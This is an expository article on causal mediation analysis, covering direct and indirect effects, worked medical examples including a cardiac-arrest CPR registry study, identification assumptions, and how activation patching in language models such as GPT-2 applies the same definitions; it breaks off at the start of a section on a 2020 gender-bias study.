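# Causal mediation analysis in neural network interpretability: from epidemiology to activation patching

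## Direct and indirect effects, and how they map onto a language model

Causal mediation analysis is a branch of statistics that divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through some intermediate variable and the part that does not. Epidemiologists and social scientists developed most of it to find out how a treatment or a social condition produces its results. For example, a nutrition course may protect people's hearts by changing what they eat, or in some other way. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* that knowing which route matters can help in designing leaner and more effective programmes. Since 2020, researchers have applied the same definitions to language models. The treatment is a change of prompt, and the intermediate variable is some internal part of the network. Activation patching, now a standard tool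 for studying what the parts of a network do, is based on these definitions.

### A drug, a headache and an aspirin

The usual illustration comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A hypothetical drug treats a disease but causes headaches as a side effect. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or may strengthen or weaken the drug. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through aspirin. Aspirin intake is the *mediator*, a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome.

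Which effect of the drug to measure then depends on the decision being made. A health authority that takes people's aspirin habits as given needs the overall difference between treated and untreated patients. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin alongside the drug needs the drug's effect at a set dose of aspirin and its effect with no aspirin. A manufacturer developing a version that doesn't cause headaches needs the effect the drug would have if every patient took whatever aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

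These quantities can differ sharply even for one person. Pearl described a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug works if we fix the aspirin at a positive dose, but does nothing if we hold the aspirin at zero, the amount the patient takes when untreated.

To state this exactly, statisticians use *potential outcomes*, the values a variable would take under conditions that may never occur. Here 1 denotes the treatment (drug) and 0 the baseline (no drug). M(1) is the amount of aspirin a patient would take with the drug, and M(0) is the amount the same patient would take without it. Y(1, m) is the patient's outcome with the drug and an aspirin dose of m. These terms can be nested, so Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome with the drug and the aspirin dose the patient would take without the drug. This combination does not ordinarily occur,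 but it is the manufacturer's case.

The *total effect* is Y(1, M(1)) minus Y(0, M(0)), since a patient left alone takes whatever dose of aspirin their treatment condition leads them to take. The *controlled direct effect* at dose m is Y(1, m) minus Y(0, m), and it may vary with m. There is no corresponding controlled indirect effect. Holding aspirin constant shuts off the aspirin route, but, as Pearl observed, no variable can be held constant to shut off the direct route while leaving the aspirin route open.

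Nested outcomes avoid this problem. The *pure indirect effect*, Y(0, M(1)) minus Y(0, M(0)), is the change in outcome if a patient doesn't get the drug but takes the aspirin they would have taken with it. The *pure direct effect*, Y(1, M(0)) minus Y(0, M(0)), is the change if the patient gets the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have without it. Pearl's other example, sex discrimination in hiring, has the same form, with qualifications as the mediator. With men as the baseline, the direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them. The indirect effect is the change if men had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men.

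### Four numbers

Suppose a patient's recovery score would be 10 with no drug and the usual aspirin, so that Y(0, M(0)) = 10. The score would be 12 with no drug and the extra aspirin, 15 with the drug and the usual aspirin, and 25 with the drug and the extra aspirin. Each effect in the table is a difference between two of these scores, except the last, which uses all four.

| Effect | Definition | Value |
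|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 25 − 10 = 15 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Total indirect effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 25 − 15 = 10 |
| Total direct effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) | 25 − 12 = 13 |
| Mediated interaction | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0)) | 25 − 12 − 15 + 10 = 8 |

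The drug alone adds 5 points and the extra aspirin alone adds 2, but the total effect is 15. The remaining 8 points, called the *mediated interaction*, appear only when the drug and the extra aspirin are present together. They equal the total indirect effect (the extra aspirin's contribution with the drug present) minus the pure indirect effect (its contribution without the drug).

The pure direct effect and the total indirect effect add up to 15 (5 + 10), as do the total direct effect and the pure indirect effect (13 + 2). The arithmetic can't assign the 8 points of interaction to the aspirin or to the drug, because they require both. If the last of the four numbers were 17, the interaction would be zero and each "pure" effect would equal its "total" counterpart, so one set of names would be enough.

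For a whole population, researchers use the same definitions and average the effects over individuals. An invented example in Pearl's *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014) shows how the two indirect effects are useful. A training programme raises the share of students who do more than three hours of homework a week from 40% to 75%. The pass rate is 20% for students with neither the programme nor the homework, 30% with the homework alone, 40% with the programme alone and 80% with both. Overall, the programme raises the pass rate from 24% to 70%, a gain of 46 percentage points.

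Without the programme, homework is worth 10 points to a student who does it. If an extra 35% of students did homework, the pass rate would therefore rise by 3.5 points, which is the pure indirect effect. With the programme, homework is worth 40 points, so the total indirect effect is 35% of 40, or 14 points. If a school replaced the programme with paid homework clubs that produced the same increase in homework, it would keep only 3.5 points, less than a tenth of the gain. If it kept the programme but students couldn't do the extra homework, it would lose 14 points, or about 30% of the gain. Pearl described the first quantity as the extent to which mediation is sufficient to explain an effect, and the second as the extent to which the effect depends on mediation.

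### From regression coefficients to potential outcomes

The older approach to mediation did not need nested outcomes because it assumed linear relationships. It grew out of the path analysis that Sewall Wright developed in the 1920s and 1930s, and its best-known version appears in a 1986 paper by the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny, which Schuler and colleagues report has nearly 125,000 citations. Baron and Kenny proposed three regressions: the outcome on the treatment, the mediator on the treatment, and the outcome on both the treatment and the mediator. Any drop in the treatment's coefficient when the mediator is added measures the indirect effect.

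In *Mediation Analysis*, VanderWeele (2016) calls this the difference method and describes it alongside the product method, which multiplies the treatment's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on the outcome. The two methods always give the same result when the mediator and outcome are continuous and the models are ordinary linear regressions. The requirement that the treatment show an overall effect in the first regression has since fallen out of favour, because effects along two routes can cancel out. Pearl (2001) cites an old example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which increase the risk of thrombosis, so a small total effect could hide two large, opposing effects.

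Interaction does more damage. Code the patient's aspirin as 0 at the usual level and 1 at the higher level, and let T stand for the treatment. The four numbers then fit the equation

Y = 10 + 5T + 2M + 8TM.

The drug's effect is 5 when M is 0 and 13 when M is 1, so the drug has no single coefficient. If a researcher studies many such patients, whose aspirin intake varies for unrelated reasons, and leaves the product term out of the regression, the drug's estimated coefficient will lie somewhere between 5 and 13, depending on the mix of patients. Including the product term does not fix the product method, which multiplies the drug's effect on aspirin (1) by the aspirin coefficient (2), gets 2, and leaves the product term's 8 unassigned. Howe, Smith and colleagues (2016) state in *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* that the conventional framework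 cannot estimate direct and indirect effects when an interaction is present.

Let θ1, θ2 and θ3 be the coefficients of T, M and TM, and let the mediator be β0 + β1T. When T goes from 0 to 1, VanderWeele's potential-outcomes formulas, without covariates, give a direct effect of θ1 + θ3β0 and an indirect effect of β1θ2 + β1θ3. These are the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect, which are 5 and 10 in the example. If θ3 is zero, both formulas reduce to those of the product method.

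In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992), the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, then the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can give a biased answer. They also showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each person receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions. The terms "pure" and "total" come from that paper. Pearl later wrote that this negative result led researchers to abandon these effects for nine years because they thought the effects had no empirical content. His 2001 paper revived them by defining them for models of any shape and stating conditions under which a study could estimate them.

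Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, then made the interaction a separate term. His three-way decomposition of 2013 splits the total effect into the pure direct effect, the pure indirect effect and the mediated interaction (5 + 2 + 8). A four-way version followed a year later and also splits the pure direct effect. Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, define its two parts as the controlled direct effect at a chosen reference level of the mediator and the remainder, called the *reference interaction*. If the patient takes no aspirin without the drug and the reference level is also no aspirin, the reference interaction is zero and the controlled direct effect is the full 5. If a patient takes some aspirin even without the drug, part of the drug's direct effect may depend on that aspirin, although the drug didn't cause the patient to take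 it.

Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argued in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that mediated interaction can carry clinical information, though statisticians have often regarded it as a nuisance. The aspirin case makes their argument plausible, because a doctor would want to know that a drug and a painkiller have a greater effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

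### Swapping the baseline, and a clash of names

In medicine it is usually obvious which condition is the baseline. But suppose we relabel the four numbers, calling "no drug" the treatment and "drug" the baseline. We measure the pure indirect effect by changing the mediator while keeping everything else at the baseline, which now means with the drug. In the old notation, this is Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1)) = 15 − 25 = −10, which is the old total indirect effect with its sign reversed.

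The same holds for any four numbers. Pearl proved in 2001 that the total effect equals the pure direct effect minus the pure indirect effect of the reverse change, here 5 − (−10) = 15. Swapping the labels also turns the old pure indirect effect of 2 into a total indirect effect of −2. Only the mediated interaction stays the same, at 8. "Pure" describes an effect measured from the condition someone has chosen to call the baseline, so it depends partly on the labels.

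Authors use "natural indirect effect" for two different quantities. Pearl uses it for the pure indirect effect, while Gao and colleagues use it for the total indirect effect, as do Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a paper on language models. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* instead names a "pure natural" and a "total natural" version of each effect.

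The total indirect effect and the pure direct effect add up to the total effect, which is convenient for reporting percentages. Pearl objected in 2014 that this achieves additivity by definition, and that the resulting indirect effect no longer describes the same change, from 0 to 1, as the direct effect. From here on, "pure indirect effect" means Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) and "total indirect effect" means Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), even where a source uses a different name.

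### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and gives every possible next token a score. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Researchers in this field often study GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, and each of its vectors holds 768 numbers.

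Every layer contains two kinds of components. *Attention heads* carry information from one token position to another. At each position, a head computes weights for that position and all earlier ones, and outputs a weighted mixture of what it extracts from them. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. The layer's *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's *neurons*.

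An *activation* is any value the network computes while processing a text, such as the output of one head at one position or the value of one neuron. Activations change with the text, while the weights (the entries of the network's matrices) are fixed after training.

Each component adds its output to a running sum, the *residual stream*, which later components take as input. Halfway through the network, the vector at a given position is the token's original vector plus everything the earlier heads and MLPs have added there. Information from an early layer can therefore reach a late one while bypassing any given component in between. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that whichever component a researcher picks as the mediator, the residual stream provides a direct path around it.

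At the last position, the network converts the final vector into one number, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary (around 50,000 in GPT-2). The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Researchers often use the difference between two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, to measure how strongly the model favours one token over the other.

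### Patching

Each of the medical terms has a counterpart in a language model. For example, the model can be given the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", with the outcome defined as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

| | Medical study | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment (1) | Drug | Prompt about France |
| Baseline (0) | No drug | Prompt about Italy |
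| Mediator, M | Aspirin intake | Activation of one component |
| Outcome, Y | Recovery score | Logit of "Paris" minus logit of "Rome" |
| Direct route | The drug's other effects on the disease | Everything that bypasses the component |

Researchers can measure the pure indirect effect through one attention head by activation patching. They first run the network on the France prompt and store the head's output, M(1). An ordinary run on the Italy prompt gives the score Y(0, M(0)). They then run the Italy prompt again, but replace the head's output with the stored one and let the later layers proceed as usual. This run gives the score Y(0, M(1)), and subtracting the ordinary Italy score gives the effect. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

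Conversely, inserting the head's Italy output into the France run gives Y(1, M(0)). Subtracting this score from the ordinary France score gives the total indirect effect.

Much of this research pairs a "clean" prompt with a "corrupted" version of it. *Denoising* puts clean activations into the corrupted run, and *noising* does the reverse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents patching, in its denoising form, as a practical application of causal mediation analysis. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that when the clean prompt counts as the treatment, denoising measures the pure indirect effect and noising measures the total indirect effect. The two effects differ by exactly the mediated interaction.

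If the four numbers in the drug example were scores from a network, denoising would credit the head with 2 and noising would credit it with 10. Both figures would be correct, but they measure different effects. Such gaps are not unusual in a transformer, because nonlinear functions in later layers combine the head's output with information that bypassed the head. Unlike a drug trial, the pair of prompts about France and Italy has no obvious baseline, and swapping their labels turns the pure indirect effect into the total indirect effect with its sign reversed.

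Overwriting a head's output changes the input of every later component, so the measured effect covers all the routes from that head to the logits. To measure a single route, a researcher needs what Pearl called a *path-specific effect*, the effect along chosen arrows of a causal diagram while all the other arrows carry baseline values. Suppose head A influences the output both directly and through a later head B. To isolate the route through B, a researcher computes B's output as if A had its France value, while everything else still receives A's Italy value.

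Exact patching needs at least one further run for each component, so testing every component in a large model takes a lot of compute. Attribution patching, a common shortcut, estimates each effect by multiplying the gradient (the rate at which the score changes as an activation changes) by the difference between the two stored activations. This assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends using attribution patching to find promising components, then exact patching to confirm them.

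For one pair of prompts, a researcher can compute all four potential outcomes by rerunning the network. A patient either took the drug or did not, so epidemiologists have to rely on assumptions about the outcomes they can't observe.

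## What a medical study must assume to separate the two effects

A study of people whose hearts stopped outside hospital shows what epidemiologists must assume and how those assumptions can fail. Cho and Sohn (2026), in *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, studied bystander CPR, which is chest compressions, rescue breathing or both, given by a member of the public before an ambulance arrives. CPR may protect the brain only by helping to restart the heart. It may also keep the brain alive until circulation returns, because compressions move some blood, perhaps a quarter to a third of the normal flow. If so, judging CPR by how many patients reach hospital with a pulse undervalues it.

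### Eighty thousand cardiac arrests

Cho and Sohn used South Korea's national registry of cardiac arrests from 2009 to 2024. They kept adults whose arrest had a cardiac or respiratory cause, and left out arrests that on-duty ambulance crews or health professionals witnessed or found. Of the 80,784 patients who remained, 59,982 (74.2%) had received bystander CPR.

The treatment (1) is bystander CPR, and the baseline (0) is no bystander CPR. The mediator, "early return", is whether the patient's circulation returned before hospital and lasted at least 20 minutes. The outcome is leaving hospital alive with brain function in the top two grades of a five-grade scale. Cho and Sohn counted deaths as unfavourable outcomes instead of studying survivors alone, because CPR affects who survives.

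The analysis used two logistic regressions, which model the probability of a yes-or-no result. The first used CPR to predict early return, and the second used CPR, early return and the product of the two to predict the outcome. Both adjusted for age, sex, calendar year, whether the arrest happened in public and whether anyone saw it. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, for the 80,012 patients whose discharge status was known.

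| Effect of bystander CPR | Survival | Survival with good brain function |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 5.27 (4.83 to 5.75) | 5.24 (4.85 to 5.60) |
| Pure direct effect | 0.69 (0.34 to 1.04) | 1.24 (0.97 to 1.51) |
| Total indirect effect, through early return | 4.58 (4.24 to 4.91) | 4.01 (3.70 to 4.28) |
| Controlled direct effect, no early return | 0.25 (−0.14 to 0.61) | 0.65 (0.41 to 0.85) |
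| Controlled direct effect, early return | 8.86 (5.97 to 11.71) | 10.31 (7.89 to 12.74) |

About 76% of the benefit to the brain passed through early return. Cho and Sohn give this figure little importance because 68% of patients with an early return had a good outcome, compared with under 2% of the others, so anything that makes early return more likely will produce most of its benefit through it. They are more interested in whether the direct effect is above zero. The direct effect is a weighted average of the two controlled direct effects. About 93% of patients would have had no early return without CPR, so the small effect of 0.65 gets most of the weight.

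"Direct" here means only that the benefit bypasses early return. Patients who recovered without one must have regained their circulation in hospital.

### One outcome per patient

The registry records one of each patient's four potential outcomes, which is Y(1, M(1)) if the patient received CPR and Y(0, M(0)) otherwise. The pure direct effect also depends on Y(1, M(0)), the outcome with CPR but with the circulation the patient would have had without it. Some CPR patients would have had the same circulation either way, so their recorded outcome equals Y(1, M(0)), but nobody can tell which patients these are.

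Cho and Sohn list four conditions for estimating the missing averages. Among patients who are alike on the measured covariates:

1. Nothing unmeasured affects both who receives CPR and the outcome.
2. Nothing unmeasured affects both early return and the outcome, among patients with the same CPR status.
3. Nothing unmeasured affects both who receives CPR and who has an early return.
4. Nothing that CPR itself changes affects both early return and the outcome, even if researchers have measured it.

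The total effect needs only the first condition, and a controlled direct effect needs the first two, as Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*. The pure and total versions of the direct and indirect effects need all four. If researchers could randomly assign CPR, the first and third conditions would hold by design. The second would still be in doubt because researchers cannot randomly assign whose heart restarts.

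In registry data, any of the four assumptions can fail. The registry doesn't record how long a patient lay without blood flow before compressions began, and information on other illnesses was missing so often that Cho and Sohn didn't use it. They computed an *E-value*, the smallest risk ratio by which an unmeasured factor would have to be associated with both CPR and the outcome to explain away a result. The E-value is 2.23 for the controlled direct effect of 0.65, and 1.81 would be enough to bring the lower confidence limit to zero. They concede that factors this strong could exist, and name how quickly someone recognised the arrest as one candidate.

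Missing records are another problem. In 190,853 otherwise eligible cases, 70% of the total, the registry didn't show whether a bystander had given CPR. Cho and Sohn recalculated the effects under different assumptions about these patients. The direct effect stayed positive, at 1.18 points if none had received bystander CPR and 0.21 if all had.

Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022) distinguish three kinds of assumption in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, and only one kind concerns confounding. Another is *consistency*, which links the potential outcomes to the records. For example, the recorded outcome of a patient who received CPR and had no early return must equal Y(1, no early return). For nested outcomes, how the mediator came to have its value must also make no difference, as Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) point out in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal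 Mediation Effects*. This is doubtful for cardiac arrest. A heart that restarts after three minutes and one that restarts after twenty both count as an early return, so if CPR restarts hearts sooner, an early return with CPR is a different event from one without it.

*Positivity* means the combinations being compared must occur among every kind of patient. All four combinations of CPR and early return occur in the registry, and the rarest (an early return without CPR) has 1,234 patients. Some of these groups become very small when divided by age, sex, place, witness and year, so the estimates for them depend on the regression having the right shape.

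### The mediation formula

If all these assumptions hold, the formula that Pearl published in 2001 gives the average of the missing outcome:

average of Y(1, M(0)) = sum over m of E[Y | 1, m] × P(m | 0)

Here E[Y | 1, m] is the average outcome among treated patients whose mediator has the value m, and P(m | 0) is the share of untreated patients with that value. The formula averages the recovery rates of treated patients, weighting the rate at each mediator value by how common that value is among untreated patients. With covariates, researchers apply the formula within each group of similar patients and then average over the groups.

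Take an invented study of 2,000 patients:

| | Early return | Recovered, with early return | Recovered, without early return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with CPR | 200 | 140 of 200 (70%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| 1,000 without CPR | 100 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |

Overall, 15.6% of patients recovered with CPR and 5.9% without it, so the total effect is 9.7 points. Without CPR, 10% of patients had an early return, so the formula gives an average Y(1, M(0)) of 0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 2% = 8.8%. The pure direct effect is 8.8 − 5.9 = 2.9 points, and the total indirect effect is 15.6 − 8.8 = 6.8 points. The average Y(0, M(1)) combines the untreated patients' recovery rates with the treated patients' rate of early return, which gives 0.20 × 50% + 0.80 × 1% = 10.8%. The pure indirect effect is then 10.8 − 5.9 = 4.9 points, and the mediated interaction is 6.8 − 4.9 = 1.9 points.

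The same arithmetic on the raw counts from the Korean registry gives a total effect of 7.6 points, with a direct effect of 1.7 and an indirect effect of 5.9. Cho and Sohn's adjusted total was 5.24, so five simple covariates accounted for nearly a third of the apparent benefit, which is a reason to take unmeasured covariates seriously.

We prove the formula in three steps. First, we split the patients by M(0), the circulation they would have had without CPR, and average Y(1, m) within each group. Next, we replace each group's average with the average of Y(1, m) over all patients. This step requires *cross-world independence*, meaning that among similar patients, M(0) carries no information about Y(1, m). The fourth condition is meant to guarantee this. Finally, we use the first three conditions to replace the potential outcomes with recorded rates.

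### Heart rhythm, the recanting witness

Cho and Sohn acknowledge that the fourth condition probably fails. Ambulance crews record a patient's initial heart rhythm, but a bystander may have started compressions by then. Some rhythms are *shockable*, meaning a defibrillator may correct them, and patients who have one tend to do better. If compressions help keep the heart in a shockable rhythm, the rhythm is a *treatment-induced confounder*, because CPR changes it and it affects both early return and the outcome.

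When Cho and Sohn added rhythm to the model, using the 66,937 patients for whom it was known, the pure direct effect on the brain fell to 0.67 points. The controlled direct effect without early return fell to 0.36 (−0.02 to 0.69), no longer distinguishable from zero. They offer two explanations. Compressions may produce shockable rhythms, in which case the adjustment removes part of CPR's real benefit. Or patients who receive CPR may have shockable rhythms more often for some other reason, in which case the adjustment removes a bias and leaves little evidence of a direct effect. The registry doesn't record rhythm before compressions, so its data can't be used to tell which is right.

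Adjusting for a consequence of treatment can introduce bias in either direction, so Cho and Sohn are too confident in calling the adjusted figures a lower bound.

Measuring rhythm better during CPR would not solve the problem. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) explain why in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. The indirect effect through early return is a path-specific effect. It includes the path CPR → rhythm → early return → outcome but excludes CPR → rhythm → outcome. Computing Y(0, M(1)) would therefore require using the with-CPR value of rhythm where it influences early return and the without-CPR value where it influences the outcome by other means.

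Avin and colleagues call such a variable a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story, because it would have to take one value for one path and a different value for the other. Formally, it is a variable other than the treatment, with a wanted path from the treatment to it and both a wanted and an unwanted path from it to the outcome. They proved that when a diagram contains one, the path-specific effect cannot be computed even from the results of every possible experiment on the variables in the diagram. If there is no recanting witness, and no unmeasured factor influences more than one variable, those results are enough to compute the effect.

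Suppose that in two imaginary populations, a third of patients would have a shockable rhythm without CPR and two thirds would have one with it. In the first population, CPR produces a shockable rhythm in a third of patients and makes no difference to the rest. In the second, it produces one in two thirds of patients and prevents one in the remaining third. Every experiment on CPR and rhythm would give the same proportions in both populations, but none would show how each patient's rhythm with CPR pairs with their rhythm without it. The indirect effect depends on that pairing, so it can differ between the populations. Avin and colleagues based their proof on a similar pair of models.

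In one example, the harsh AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. We might want to know AZT's effect on survival if antibiotics influenced survival only as much as they would have without AZT. This effect can't be identified from data because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, which makes it a "recanting witness". The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in the example's causal diagram headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

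The theorem applies when nothing is known about the shape of the relationships. In a linear model, treatment shifts the witness by the same amount in everyone, so its value with treatment determines its value without treatment, and the effect can be computed.

### An assumption that no trial can enforce

Andrews and Didelez (2020) showed in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* that the fourth condition is not the same as cross-world independence, although many researchers, including Cho and Sohn, treat it as if it were. In their example, the treatment is knee replacement, the mediator is walking speed and the outcome is quality of life. They imagine a genetic marker that damages knee joints and so slows people down, but can't affect an artificial joint. In people who have the operation, the marker instead worsens scarring, which lowers their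 quality of life.

So without surgery, the marker affects only walking speed, and with surgery it affects only quality of life. It doesn't confound the two in either group, and surgery doesn't change anyone's genes, so all four conditions on the list hold. But M(0) and Y(1, m) both depend on the marker, so cross-world independence fails and the mediation formula gives the wrong answer.

The obvious experiment to check for the error is a four-arm trial that randomizes both the treatment and the mediator. This gives the average of Y(1, m) for each m, but not the relationship between Y(1, m) and M(0) in the same person. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes a similar case, involving a drug for river blindness, in which a four-arm trial would show no sign of confounding although the formula is wrong. To observe Y(1, M(0)), researchers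 would have to withhold treatment, record the mediator, return the patient to the starting point, and then treat the patient with the mediator set to the recorded value. This is occasionally possible when a treatment's effects wear off completely, but not with a cardiac arrest. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states that "no physical experiment can ensure" the assumption.

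Andrews and Didelez simulated the knee example with 327,680 combinations of parameters. For a yes-or-no outcome and medically plausible parameters, the formula's error stayed within about 4 percentage points. That can still be large relative to the effect. In one of the worst cases, the true direct effect was −5.5 points and the formula gave −1.7. No known gene has all the properties of the marker in the example. Andrews and Didelez chose the settings to make the assumption fail, so the simulation shows how large the error can be but not how often it occurs.

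A study can also drop the assumption of cross-world independence and accept a range of answers. Robins and colleagues give limits for the pure direct effect that hold however M(0) and Y(1, m) are related. For the raw counts from the CPR study, assuming no other confounding, the limits are −4.2 and +3.6 points. This range includes the formula's 1.7 but also negative values, so the sign of the direct effect is unknown without cross-world independence.

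### The dispute over cross-world quantities

Pearl's causal models imply cross-world independence. Each variable is a function of its causes and its own background factors. These factors are independent of those of every other variable and stay the same whatever the treatment. Robins prefers models that assume independence only within a single world, where an experiment could in principle check it. Two researchers can therefore draw the same diagram and disagree about whether it lets them compute a pure direct effect. In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Robins and Richardson (2010) compared four classes of model, including a new one that makes as few assumptions about potential outcomes as possible.

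Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose went further in *Mediation misgivings* (2014), questioning whether epidemiologists should try to estimate these effects at all. Women on hormone replacement therapy see doctors more often and have more mammograms, so some of their extra breast cancer diagnoses are cases that doctors would otherwise have missed. The indirect effect through screening is defined by imagining that women not on the therapy get the mammograms they would have had on it. No health service could arrange this, because nobody knows which women would have had them. Naimi and colleagues conclude that such effects can't guide policy, and recommend controlled direct effects instead.

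Pearl had argued in 2001 that some real decisions correspond to these quantities because they disable a route without fixing any variable. For example, if a law stops employers from finding out an applicant's sex, any remaining difference in hiring is the indirect effect through qualifications. Likewise, a firm that conceals a decision from a competitor wants to know the decision's effect without the competitor's reaction. These examples are convincing because someone can disable the route, but they don't help with mammograms or cardiac arrest, where natural effects have to be justified as descriptions of a mechanism.

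Imai and colleagues accept the effects and focus on how wrong the estimates might be. They assume *sequential ignorability*, which means that treatment is as good as random given the covariates measured beforehand, and that the mediator is as good as random given those covariates and the treatment. The second condition includes cross-world independence because it covers outcomes under both treatments.

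They applied it to an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally and then rated their tolerance for the Klan. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The experimenters could randomly assign the report, but not the students' concern for public order, a proposed mediator. Whichever report they saw, conservative students might have been more concerned about order and, in some cases, more sympathetic to the Klan.

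Imai and colleagues therefore recommend a *sensitivity analysis*, which recalculates the effect for various strengths of hidden confounding. Their method deals with confounders that exist before treatment, but Andrews and Didelez knew of no such method for cross-world confounders like the genetic marker.

Applied research has lagged behind both camps. Rijnhart and colleagues reviewed 174 observational studies from 2015 to 2019 and found that 123 still used the older regression methods and that most did no sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding. In *Mediated probabilities of causation*, Rubinstein, Cuellar and Malinsky (2025) call cross-world independence a strong assumption that cannot be enforced. They note that researchers routinely make it, and they make a version of it themselves.

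### Substitutes

Critics of cross-world quantities have three main alternatives. The first is the controlled direct effect, which researchers could measure in an experiment if they were able to set the mediator. They can estimate it even when there are treatment-induced confounders, provided they measure those confounders and use a suitable method. Cho and Sohn's main argument relies on this effect, since if patients still benefit when early return is fixed at "no", that benefit can't have come through early return. But the controlled direct effect has no indirect counterpart, so researchers can't use it to work out how much of the benefit did come through early return.

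*Interventional effects* replace each patient's own M(0) with a random draw. Everyone receives CPR, and a lottery then decides who has an early return, with the same probability as for similar patients without CPR. The definition doesn't depend on any patient's unobserved circulation, so cross-world independence isn't needed. If there is no treatment-induced confounder, the mediation formula still applies, and the invented study gives the same 8.8%. Cho and Sohn explain their natural effects in plain language as shifts in the *probability* of early return, which fits this definition better than their own. However, the result describes the effect of a lottery rather than what happens inside any patient. Andrews and Didelez add that the direct and indirect parts may not sum to the total effect, particularly when there is a treatment-induced confounder.

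The *separable effects* approach divides the treatment instead. Robins and colleagues developed it from an example like Pearl's, in which the treatment is smoking, the mediator is high blood pressure and the outcome is a heart attack. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances in smoke don't affect blood pressure. A smoker of nicotine-free cigarettes would have a non-smoker's blood pressure but still suffer the other harms of smoking, so their outcome would be Y(1, M(0)). Given data on ordinary smokers and people who have quit, and no confounding between blood pressure and heart attacks, the mediation formula predicts the heart-attack rate among smokers of nicotine-free cigarettes. A trial of these cigarettes could prove the prediction wrong.

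This makes the claim testable, but only if the treatment has parts that researchers could give separately, each acting along its own route. CPR has no obvious parts like this, because the same compressions send blood to the brain and help restart the heart.

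## Gender bias in GPT-2: the first mediation study of a language model

In a language model, a researcher can directly compute the kind of outcome that Cho and Sohn had to estimate. In 2020, Jesse Vig, Sebastian Gehrmann, Yonatan Belinkov and their co-authors used this to apply Pearl's direct and indirect effects to GPT-2. They wanted to know which parts of the network make GPT-2 follow "nurse" with "she" and "doctor" with "he".

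The work exists in two versions, both by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020). *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, covers only GPT-2 and focuses on whether a few components account for most of the effect. The longer version, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, adds other models and other measures of bias. It also examines how the components' effects combine and whether direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

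One author, Daniel Nevo of Tel Aviv University, came from biostatistics. Nevo's CV (2023) lists a fellowship from 2015 to 2018 in the biostatistics and epidemiology departments of Harvard's school of public health. It also lists a 2017 paper on estimating the proportion of an effect that passes through a mediator, and a 2018 paper with VanderWeele and others. So the method reached language models partly through someone who had worked on it in medicine.

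### What earlier methods missed

Before this study, many researchers studied language models by *probing*, which means training a small separate classifier to predict some property, such as the gender of a word, from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may never use that information. It is also hard to tell how much of the classifier's success comes from the network's representations and how much from the classifier's own training. Vig and colleagues cite Barrett and others, who showed that classifiers trained to detect bias relied on accidental patterns in their training data and failed on new data.

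Behavioural tests have the opposite weakness. A researcher writes pairs of sentences that differ only in gender and compares the model's outputs. This measures the bias but doesn't show where in the network it arises.

Mediation analysis connects the two by changing an internal value and measuring what happens to the output. Zhao and Hastie had already used it on simpler prediction models in 2019, but they measured only total effects and controlled direct effects, which can't show how much of an effect passes through a given component.

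### "The nurse said that"

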